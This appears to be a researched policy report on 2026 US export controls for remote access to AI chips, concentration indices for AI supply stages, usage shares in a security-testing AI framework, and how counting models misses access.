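The user-based requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. A large amount is more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among the embargoed countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese because the test is where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Data centres that American companies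 run abroad are not exempt.

Formally, BIS still regulates the chips, not the rental. If a data centre begins serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats this as a transfer of the chips within the country, even though the chips do not move. The centre's owner or operator must then apply for the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

The destination-based requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and can add others. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

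| Situation | Licence needed? | Who applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go to a French data centre with no Chinese customers | No | Nobody |
| Chips go to a French data centre that will serve Alibaba above the threshold | Yes | The supplier |
| A Japanese data centre that already has its chips begins serving Alibaba above the threshold | Yes | The data centre's owner or operator |
| Chips go to a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes | The supplier |
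| Chips go to an American cloud company in Malaysia with only Malaysian customers | No, but the supplier must report monthly | Nobody |

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each application on its merits, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent large numbers of chips with its approval.

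One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could probably rent chips abroad to choose the videos in its users' feeds, provided it used the chips for nothing else, such as training a chatbot, and the supplier reported the arrangement.

The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which nobody had enforced. That rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models. The US government has therefore tightened control over the machines that run models while dropping a control on the models themselves.

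### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

Total Processing Performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. BIS takes the number of calculations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 2,000 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP per chip

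12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Reuters also put the threshold at about 750 H100s, which would cost roughly $19 million at about $25,000 each. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 35,000 trillion calculations per second in dense workloads. If that figure is for 4-bit numbers, each chip has a TPP of 140,000, and 86 of them would pass the threshold.

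The threshold counts only the computing power that companies from the restricted countries can use, so a centre with 5,000 H100s that rents 400 of them to Chinese companies stays below it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. Natixis expects the threshold to affect almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies.

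A Chinese company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. This could work for answering users' requests, which each site can handle independently. It would be much less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so connecting the sites would put the company over the limit.

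### Early effects

Moonshot shows how much a developer can depend on rented chips. It expects longer gaps between its releases, and a person quoted by Reuters in The Business Times said it could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. That person said computing power available in China could not make up for losing all overseas access. Moonshot also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The rule may delay Z.ai's next model too.

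Moonshot has stepped up its search for computing power in Europe, but the rule would still apply there. A European data centre would need a licence to give Moonshot more computing power than the threshold if it used chips subject to US controls. The same applies in Japan. *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* describes Japan as outside the new rule, but that is true only of the destination requirement. Natixis notes that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall within the rule.

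Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers are trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, who runs the startup Liquid Compute. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that, on Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The price had already been falling in October, before the rule, so the rule cannot be the only cause of the decline. Jain's company is building an exchange for computing power, so it benefits from attention to these prices.

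The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Several bankers said they had paused or declined to join loans for data centres that depended on Chinese customers. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, bought mostly with debt, must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A data centre that loses one large Chinese tenant could therefore start losing money even if it is otherwise busy.

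### Objections to the rule

Restricting access to American chips gives Chinese developers a reason to buy Chinese ones. Moonshot plans to ask domestic chipmakers about using their processors for training, and DeepSeek has been adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's chips are still far behind. Tom's Hardware lists the upcoming Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 8,000 TPP, which is half the score of an H100. In the short term, the rule will probably slow Chinese developers more than it helps Huawei. Over several years, orders from developers that can no longer rent Nvidia chips could help Huawei improve.

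US policy on selling chips to China has also been less strict than the rule might suggest. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. If BIS approves many of those sales, Chinese companies will have less need to rent computing power.

The rule also burdens countries that have no dispute with the United States. Natixis estimates that 32% of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, and more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The region's banks supplied 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that its data centres have raised since 2023. A Malaysian cloud company now needs its supplier to get a licence for every advanced chip it imports, while an American competitor can set up in the same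 country with only a reporting requirement. A Malaysian hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented machines may find cheaper capacity this winter, but it could eventually have fewer local hosts to choose from.

BIS replies that these countries carry a higher risk of diversion. The companies it blacklisted alongside Megaspeed came from three of the five countries, which is some evidence for that claim, though none came from Indonesia or Brazil. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The new rule is milder in one respect than the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide.

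Lawyers question whether BIS had the power to make the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use, but Congress has not passed it. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It also says some past rentals broke the 2023 rule, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and urges the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. The National Law Review objects that companies had reason to think BIS allowed the business it is treating as illegal.

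Enforcement depends on knowing who benefits from the computing power. A company in Singapore with no Chinese owners could rent 1,000 H100s, train a model and hand it to a customer in Shanghai. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule covers models trained for or supplied to restricted companies, and that being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowledge. But a data centre operator sees its tenant's contract and payments, and may never learn what the tenant is training or for whom.

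BIS requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers and to keep the answers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). This should catch careless suppliers and data centres that hide their customers. It will be less effective against a customer that gives convincing false answers, and honest data centres may turn away legitimate customers whose ownership is hard to trace.

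## Measuring how concentrated supply is

A customer refused by one supplier is better off if the market has many others. Economists have a few simple measures of how much of a market a small number of suppliers hold. The best known is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to decide which mergers to examine. Researchers have applied it to several parts of the AI industry in 2026, with scores from about 120 to 10,000. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a supplier and how they measured its share.

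### How the index works

To calculate the HHI, take each supplier's share of the market in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ to sₙ are the shares of the n suppliers. The US Department of Justice's guide *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, whose squares add up to 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A single supplier would score 100², or 10,000, and thousands of tiny ones would score close to zero. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so one firm with 30% of the market adds 900 points, while 30 firms with 1% each add 30 in total. Some researchers use fractions instead of percentages, so their scores run from 0 to 1 and need to be multiplied by 10,000 to match this scale.

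Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. A score of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal suppliers, and 2,600 to about 3.8. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the probability that two randomly chosen purchases came from the same supplier, which is 26% at a score of 2,600.

US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines. A score of 1,800 is equivalent to about 5.6 equal suppliers. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the index. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab points, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount, so two firms with 10% each would add 200. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the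 threshold for high concentration at 2,500. The agencies decided to keep the 1,800 threshold at the start of the second Trump administration, according to The Global Legal Post.

A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest two, three or four firms. It ignores how those firms divide their share. Three firms with 20% each and three firms with 50%, 5% and 5% both hold 60% together, but the first group adds 1,200 points to the HHI and the second adds 2,550.

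The Gini coefficient measures how unequal suppliers' market shares are. It is the sum of the differences in percentage share between every pair of suppliers, divided by 100 times the number of suppliers. It is 0 when all suppliers have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many suppliers has nearly the whole market. It does not measure how few suppliers there are, so a market with two equal suppliers and one with 200 equal suppliers both score 0.

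### One invented market, four scores

Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of all use of AI models. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, which is above the American threshold but equivalent to more than four equal suppliers.

Now suppose only A and B have models good at finding software flaws. Customers who want help drafting letters still have five suppliers to choose from, but those who need to find flaws have two. A's share of that smaller market is 30 ÷ 55, or 54.5%, and B's is 45.5%, which gives an HHI of about 5,040. This assumes customers looking for flaws divide between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else.

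The five developers also need hosts. If host X carries A, C and E, and host Y carries B and D, X handles 60% of use and Y handles 40%, so the HHI by host is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. If one government has the power to stop all five developers, 100% of use depends on it and the HHI by government is 10,000.

| What the index counts | Shares | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent | Largest two together | Gini |
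|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 | 4.4 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Developers with the dual-use capability | 54.5, 45.5 | 5,040 | 2.0 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Hosts | 60, 40 | 5,200 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Governments able to stop supply | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The Gini coefficient falls as customers' choice narrows, because the few remaining suppliers have more equal market shares. It can also rise when customers have lost nothing. If five new developers with almost no users entered the market, the Gini coefficient for developers would rise from 0.20 to 0.60, while the HHI would stay at about 2,250.

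The last two rows use the index outside its usual purpose. A government that can stop supply sells nothing, so its "share" is the share of use that it could prevent. A, host X and the government also don't compete with one another. A's customers need all three to allow their requests, so a low score for developers cannot make up for a high score for hosts or governments. In June, the US government showed that one government can cut off a developer's models for every customer at once.

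The score for hosts also depends on the assumption that each developer uses only one host. If all five sold through both X and Y, and customers split evenly between them, the index would still be 5,000, but neither host could keep a customer from using any of the models. Scores by shareholder would be even less useful for a company like Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google hold large stakes without votes.

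### From models to chipmaking machines

In the August 2026 working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu calculated or collected HHI scores for the main stages of the AI industry. The table shows seven of these scores, each with the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Stage | What the shares measure | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
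|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Frontier models released in 2025 | Not given | About 490 | 20 |
| Model use | Use through OpenRouter on 20 July 2026 | 19% (largest) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue in 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Market share in 2025 | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share in 2025 | 57% (largest) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
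| Advanced packaging | Market share in 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Number of makers | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the smallest features on a chip. Akimitsu has no full concentration score for AI chips themselves, but one firm sells about 86% of them. Squaring that share alone gives 7,396, so the score is at least that high.

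Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on developers, the least concentrated part of the industry, and neglects the suppliers of physical inputs. The evidence for the highest concentration scores is strong, because nobody disputes that ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The scores for models and cloud services are less reliable.

The figure for model use comes from one day on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. It leaves out people who use a chatbot directly and companies that buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so their use is probably more evenly spread than use across the whole market. About 66% of activity on the service went to Chinese open-weight models and 33% to American developers. Counting large companies with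 their own contracts would probably change that balance. Akimitsu calls the figure a stand-in for the whole market and warns that it changes from month to month.

The score of 490 for developers counts every release equally, so a developer that published four little-used models would count four times as much as one that published a single popular model. The 2025 sample, from Epoch AI's database, contains 164 models, far more than the handful that could match the best at finding software flaws. Akimitsu also grouped the same releases by the developer's country. That index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because developers in the United States and China account for almost all of the releases. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, up to July.

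For cloud services, Akimitsu uses revenue in place of computing capacity. The revenue comes from cloud infrastructure in general, including machines rented for ordinary websites and databases. A cloud company could have a modest share of that revenue and still be the only host for a model that a particular customer needs.

Some data sources group small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu leaves this group out of the sum of squared shares, so each score is a lower bound. The effect is small when the group is small. For example, TSMC's 90% share of packaging gives a score of 8,100, which would rise only to 8,200 even if a single company held the other 10%. If the unnamed firms held 30% of a market, the score could be up to 900 points too low.

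One reason to measure each stage separately is that several monopolies in a row can raise prices more than a single monopoly would, a result Akimitsu credits to the economist Joseph Spengler. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a service at a price of p, and supplying it costs nothing. A single monopolist would earn the most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If a monopoly developer instead sells through a monopoly host, and each sets the price that earns it the most, the developer charges the host 50 per unit, the host charges customers 75, and customers buy only 25 units.

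For some inputs, however, the price hardly matters. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 0.1%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is one such input. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, which gives an HHI of 9,804. A chipmaker can easily pay more for gallium but cannot do without it. China began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

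Similar reasoning probably applies to models that find software flaws. A hospital would spend only a small part of its budget on such a model, so a price rise would hurt it much less than losing access just as attackers found a flaw in its patient-record system. The HHI measures how supply is divided, but not how long a customer could manage without a supplier.

The stages also differ in how fast a refusal takes effect. If ASML refused to sell another machine, existing chips would keep running, and the supply of new ones would fall short later. A developer or host can deny a customer access the same day. Akimitsu's claim that the greatest risk lies with the physical inputs is therefore more convincing for the future supply of AI than for a hospital that needs a model this week.

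### Counting relationships between companies

Sales figures miss some of the ways AI companies depend on one another, such as investment, shared research and supplies of data. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map these relationships from public documents. They started with 36 model developers and suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Hugging Face, and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments, mergers and similar deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026.

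A language model then processed more than 13,000 documents and listed the pairs of organisations that each described as connected, along with the kind of relationship. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of these entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that were no longer available and one had the wrong status. This suggests that most of the recorded relationships are real, but the check does not measure how many the search missed.

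The team kept only established relationships between companies and calculated each company's share of them. It also split the network into overlapping parts by the type or subject of the relationship. The table gives the team's HHI on its original scale of 0 to 1 and converted to the usual scale of 0 to 10,000.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI (0 to 1) | HHI (0 to 10,000) | Equal-sized equivalent | Share of top 10% | Gini |
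|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.020 | 200 | 51 | 80% | 0.835 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 120 | 83 | 73% | 0.780 |
| Supply of goods, services or access | 1,705 | 0.025 | 250 | 40 | 79% | 0.831 |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 0.054 | 540 | 18 | 86% | 0.881 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 260 | 38 | 71% | 0.764 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 360 | 28 | 85% | 0.873 |

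Cen and colleagues call the network highly concentrated, even though its highest HHI is 540, less than a third of the American threshold. They compare the scores with an equal division among all 3,677 companies in the network, in which two randomly chosen relationships would involve the same company 0.027% of the time. The actual figure is about 2%, some 72 times higher. The top 10% of companies account for 80% of relationships, but that group has more than 360 members, and no single company dominates.

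These scores are lower than Akimitsu's mainly because the two studies measure different things. Akimitsu measures market shares, such as TSMC's 90% of packaging, while Cen and colleagues measure shares of reported relationships, so a contract worth billions can count the same as a small pilot project. Their category for chips and computing power also combines many kinds of business and includes both buyers and sellers. TSMC is one of 740 companies there, although most of the others could not replace it. Cen and colleagues note that weighting companies by revenue would probably produce higher scores.

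The count also depends on how often the press writes about a relationship. Repeated mentions of the same pair and the same kind of relationship within a month count once. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in 48 months, with investment mentioned in all 48, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so they account for at least 134 entries. Two companies that announced a ten-year supply contract once might account for a single entry.

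Cen and colleagues also used the same data to rank companies by how far up the supply chain they are, so a company scores highly if it supplies other suppliers. TSMC ranked first, so this method comes closer to identifying its importance. The ranking shows where a failure could spread from, but not whether customers could find a substitute.

The choice of the 36 starting names also affects the results, because every search included one of them and so returned more about those companies than others. The score for models is equivalent to about 28 equal companies. Cen and colleagues see this as a sign that supply is fairly concentrated and that their coverage is good, because 28 is below 36. But a search built around 36 names would tend to produce a network centred on them even if the market was not. The team acknowledges this bias and the lack of private contracts. Most of its sources are in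 English.

The study's conclusion about the trend is also doubtful. Cen and colleagues infer that concentration has risen since late 2022 from upward trends in the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and the equal-sized equivalent. The first two fell during 2023 before rising. A higher equal-sized equivalent, however, means a lower HHI, and so less concentration. All three measures can rise together if many small companies join the network while more large ones become active, because the gap between large and small then grows even as the largest lose some of their share. For a customer worried about depending on one supplier, the fall in the HHI matters more than the rise in the Gini coefficient, though neither measure is based on how much anyone buys.

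### Which models security testers use

Neither study separates dual-use capabilities from the rest of AI. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) provides a rare measure of actual use in one dual-use field, cybersecurity. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes CAI, a free framework that lets people use a language model to run security tools and carry out multi-step tests or attacks. CAI sends records of each session to the company unless the user turns this off. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Alias Robotics collected 230,935 sessions from 123 countries.

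An automatic classification matched about 36% of users' instructions to the framework with patterns associated with offensive work, and 4.4% with defensive patterns. Many of the offensive instructions came from training exercises or authorised tests, so the 36% figure does not measure crime.

The records show which company's model answered each call. A call is one request to a model and its reply, and a single instruction often leads to several calls.

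| Model supplier | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Alias Robotics | 16.9% |
| Alibaba | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek | 9.3% |
| Google | 9.3% |
| Z.ai | 3.8% |
| Meta | 3.4% |
| Four smaller suppliers | 2.8% |

These shares give an HHI of about 1,450, roughly what seven suppliers of equal size would give. That is a little higher than Akimitsu's score for general use on OpenRouter. Both figures cover users who had chosen a tool that makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably leave out people tied to a single supplier.

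Alias Robotics is a supplier in the market it describes. Its models are defaults in the framework, and one of them, alias1, received about 15% of all calls, more than any other model. Excluding the company's models raises the HHI to about 1,680, because the remaining suppliers' shares grow, but the score is below 1,800 either way. Alias Robotics shares the data only with partners and selected customers, so the numbers are hard for outsiders to check.

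Calls are an imperfect measure of dependence, because a model that needs ten calls to finish a job gets a larger share than one that needs two. Research projects also ran many experimental versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which probably increased Alibaba's share. Most users the company could locate were in Europe. The records end in May 2026, when only vetted users had Claude Mythos Preview, and it is not among the most used models in the data. The framework's users were choosing among models they could get, so their choices are weak evidence of who controlled the strongest one.

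Grouping the suppliers by country changes the result, as it did with Akimitsu's developers. American companies supplied the models for about 54% of the calls, Chinese companies for 26% and Alias Robotics for 17%, which gives an HHI of about 3,890. These shares overstate how much access governments could cut off, because some calls went to open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, which users may have run on their own machines.

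Mayoral-Vilches is more concerned about what suppliers learn. In 1,059 sessions, users had pasted passwords, access keys or similar secrets into their instructions. He argues that a handful of model companies now receive a large share of the world's hacking and security work, so a breach at one of them, or political misuse of its records, could cause widespread damage. He proposes that each organisation run a specialised model on its own machines. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in that advice, and it collects the same kind of information by default. Still, a hospital that sends the details of its network to an outside supplier does face this risk.

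### What a high score does not prove

A high HHI indicates that customers may be at risk, but it does not establish that a company has market power. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing much business. ProMarket describes concentration as an indicator of potential harm. Akimitsu summarises stronger cautions from several economists. Carl Shapiro warns that a firm may gain share because it is more efficient, so investigators need to know why concentration rose. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton oppose inferring market power directly from a concentration score, and Chad Syverson notes that the answer depends on how researchers define and measure it.

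Defining the market differently can even reverse the trend in measured concentration. One study found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Another found that the typical narrow product market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019, although the better-known finding is that concentration in the American economy has risen. Akimitsu argues that the high scores for chipmaking are justified because buyers have few or no substitutes at those stages. This argument is strongest for lithography, but it does not apply to a broad category such as "AI models", because models differ so much in what they can do.

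Competitors can also enter quickly. In April 2026, a market limited to announced models that matched Mythos Preview at finding software flaws would have scored 10,000. By late June, OpenAI's reportedly comparable model would have lowered the score to 5,000 if the two had equal shares, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could have lowered it further in August. A company that expects rivals within months has less reason to exploit its customers than one protected from competition for years, but it can still refuse individual applicants in the meantime.

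A low score can mislead customers in the opposite direction. It could mislead the Pentagon, for example, which had many AI suppliers but only one or two with the strongest cyber models. The HHI also doesn't measure bargaining power, and the Pentagon has far more of that than a volunteer who maintains open-source software, who has almost none.

### Why concentration may persist

In their 2025 article *Concentrating Intelligence*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market for general-purpose models to tend towards concentration. According to Akimitsu's summary, they attribute this to economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent.

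Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If two developers each spend $1 billion on training, one with ten million customers needs to recover $100 per customer, while one with a million customers needs to recover $1,000. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. It can also spread the cost of specialist staff and expensive data over more customers.

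Economies of scope arise when one investment serves several purposes. General improvements in coding also make a model better at exploiting software flaws, so a developer with millions of ordinary customers can pay for a better hacking model largely out of its other business. A company that sells only security tools has to recover the cost from far fewer customers. This suggests that the strongest dual-use models will mostly come from the companies that already lead in general-purpose models.

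Distillation and open-weight models work against this tendency by reducing what a company must spend to get a strong model. Akimitsu's score for developers, based on releases, has stayed near 500 since 2023. This doesn't contradict Korinek and Vipra, because their argument concerns the cost of competing at the top, and a count that includes more than a hundred models a year cannot show how many companies compete there. Each company's share of the use of the strongest models would be a better test, but it would partly reflect whom the company had agreed to serve.

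## What counts of models and owners show when capability is sold as access

AI companies rarely publish who uses each model and how much, so researchers who want to know how far a capability has spread often count models, developers, data centres or chips instead. Such counts suit technologies that users must own, such as fighter jets. They are a much weaker guide to the spread of AI capabilities, because most users own no model, and a developer can build one and let almost nobody use it.

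### The main counts

Most published counts of AI models rely on Epoch AI's database. In late November 2026, it listed 3,731 models and, where possible, recorded each one's developer, country, date of development and training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Akimitsu used the database to score the concentration of developers, and Stanford HAI used it for the model counts in its annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

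| Count | What it includes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, all years | Models with, for example, over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users or record performance | 1,128 |
| Frontier models, all years | Models among the five with the most training compute when they came out | 138 |
| Akimitsu's "frontier" models, 2025 | Probably models trained with at least 10²³ calculations | 164 (79 Chinese, 68 American) |
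| Stanford HAI's notable models, 2025 | Models that Epoch AI had marked as notable by February 2026 | 95 (50 American, 30 Chinese) |
| Models above 10²⁵ calculations | Publicly disclosed models up to mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| RAND's biological tools | Leading tools that its index scored for risk | 57 (13 in the highest class) |

Akimitsu and Stanford used the same database but different rules for which models to count, so China led in 2025 by Akimitsu's count and the United States by Stanford's. Akimitsu probably counted the models that Epoch AI records as possibly trained with at least 10²³ calculations, since there are 521 of those and Akimitsu's yearly counts for 2022 to 2026 add up to 506. Akimitsu's 164 models cannot be the ones Epoch AI marks as frontier, because there have only ever been 138 of those. The 10²³ threshold is low, as Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released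 in 2023, took about 210 times as much. A list with that threshold includes many middling models, and China produces a lot of them. Stanford's list leaves out models that are rarely cited and little used.

Small differences in the rules can also change the counts. One page of Epoch AI's documentation defines a frontier model as one of the top five by training compute at release, while another says the top ten. Stanford HAI stresses that its list is a curated selection, "not a census", and that it may count a model more than once if the model's authors work in several countries. Counts for recent years are also too low. Akimitsu counts only 23 models for the first seven months of 2026, but Epoch AI warns that it can take months to add less prominent ones.

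Training compute is a popular measure because it correlates with benchmark performance, and outsiders can often estimate it when the developer doesn't disclose it. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI found 33 models above that threshold and could not rule out 22 more. Going by the names on its list, twelve developers trained the 33, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. It calls its evidence for ten of the 33 speculative. When it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so some models are probably on the wrong side of the threshold.

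The newest models on that list date from around mid-2025, so it includes neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6. In June 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass a threshold ten times higher by the start of 2027. Even with an up-to-date list of that kind, readers could count the large models but couldn't tell whether any of them can find software flaws.

Counts of computing power usually group it by owner or country. Gomes, for example, puts the American share of large AI clusters at about three-quarters. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count gives the same weight to a small server hall as to a giant training site. Its estimate of world AI computing capacity, equal to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, is more useful for comparing sites or countries because it accounts for size.

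Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also describes estimates by user, updated in September 2026, of how much computing power the main developers "rent or use". These estimates differ greatly from counts by owner because Anthropic and OpenAI run much of their work on other companies' chips. Counting by user is also harder. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab are wide because nobody outside knows how their parent companies divide chips among their laboratories, cloud customers and other products.

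Counting tools works best in biology. The 2025 index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rates 13 biological tools as most worrying. About eight of them are fully open, and at most five have a holder who could still refuse access. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can run an open tool, so a list of open tools is also roughly a list of what outsiders can use.

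### Four errors that access causes

The most obvious error in counting models and owners is to miss people who use models they don't own. In 2025, the most common way to release a notable model was through an API, which Stanford HAI records for 45 of the 95. Epoch AI's entry for such a model lists the developer and the developer's country but has no field for customers. The entries therefore omit the hospital engineer who searches her code with Claude, and the users in 123 countries whose sessions Alias Robotics collected from its hacking framework. This omission makes a capability look rarer than it is. It also makes countries look better supplied than they are, because a developer can refuse a hospital in Ohio access to the model it needs even though the United States has 68 frontier models.

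A count of services can include the same model several times, which Epoch AI mostly avoids by giving each model one record. A buyer can get Claude from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These look like four suppliers, and they do protect the buyer if one of the cloud companies closes an account, but in June the export order on Fable 5 closed every route at once. The 23 hosts of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models that Li and colleagues found in China are more independent of one another, because each can run the published weights without DeepSeek's permission, but they all depend on DeepSeek for a successor.

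The same mistake can happen when counting chips. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A total of the chips companies own and a total of the chips developers use can both be correct, but adding them together counts SpaceX's rented chips twice.

Resale can lead researchers to credit the wrong supplier. A survey of programmers in the summer of 2026 might have recorded that many of them used Cursor, although models from OpenAI and other developers generated the code. The effect on the HHI can be large. Suppose a developer sells 40% of a capability directly and three resellers sell 20% each, all using that developer's model. The HHI is 1,600 + 3 × 400 = 2,800 when counted by seller, but 10,000 when counted by developer.

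Some shadow APIs appear to swap the advertised model for another, so a company that reports using Gemini through such a service may unknowingly be using something else. Epoch AI records when a developer built a model on an earlier one, and has such an entry for 709 models. It has no similar field for companies that resell a model unchanged.

The remaining error is to count a model as available when nobody can use it. A list of models by release date would have included Fable 5 throughout the 18 days of the export order. Epoch AI's data include a publication date but no withdrawal date. Its list of models above 10²⁵ calculations also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI marks as still in training.

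The label for withheld models causes the opposite problem. Epoch AI uses "Unreleased" for models the public cannot access, and Stanford HAI uses it for models open "only to their developers or select partners". Under either definition, Mythos Preview would have had the same label in June as an experimental model never used outside a laboratory, even though about 200 organisations were using it to search some of the world's most important software.

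### One model, about 200 users and very few vetoes

It is better to ask separately who holds each item, who may use it, and who could stop a particular user without anyone else's help. The table gives the answers for Mythos Preview after Project Glasswing grew in June, for the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and for a rented cluster.

| | Mythos Preview, early June 2026 | GLM-5.3, since August 2026 | SpaceX's chips, rented to Anthropic |
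|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | One developer, Anthropic | Z.ai and everyone who has downloaded the weights, a number nobody knows | One owner, SpaceX |
| Who may use it | About 200 organisations | In practice, anyone with enough computing power or an account with a host | Anthropic and, indirectly, its customers |
| Who could stop a user alone | Anthropic, the US government and, for members who go through a cloud company, that company | Nobody, if the user runs a copy on their own machines | SpaceX, within the limits of its contract, and the US government |

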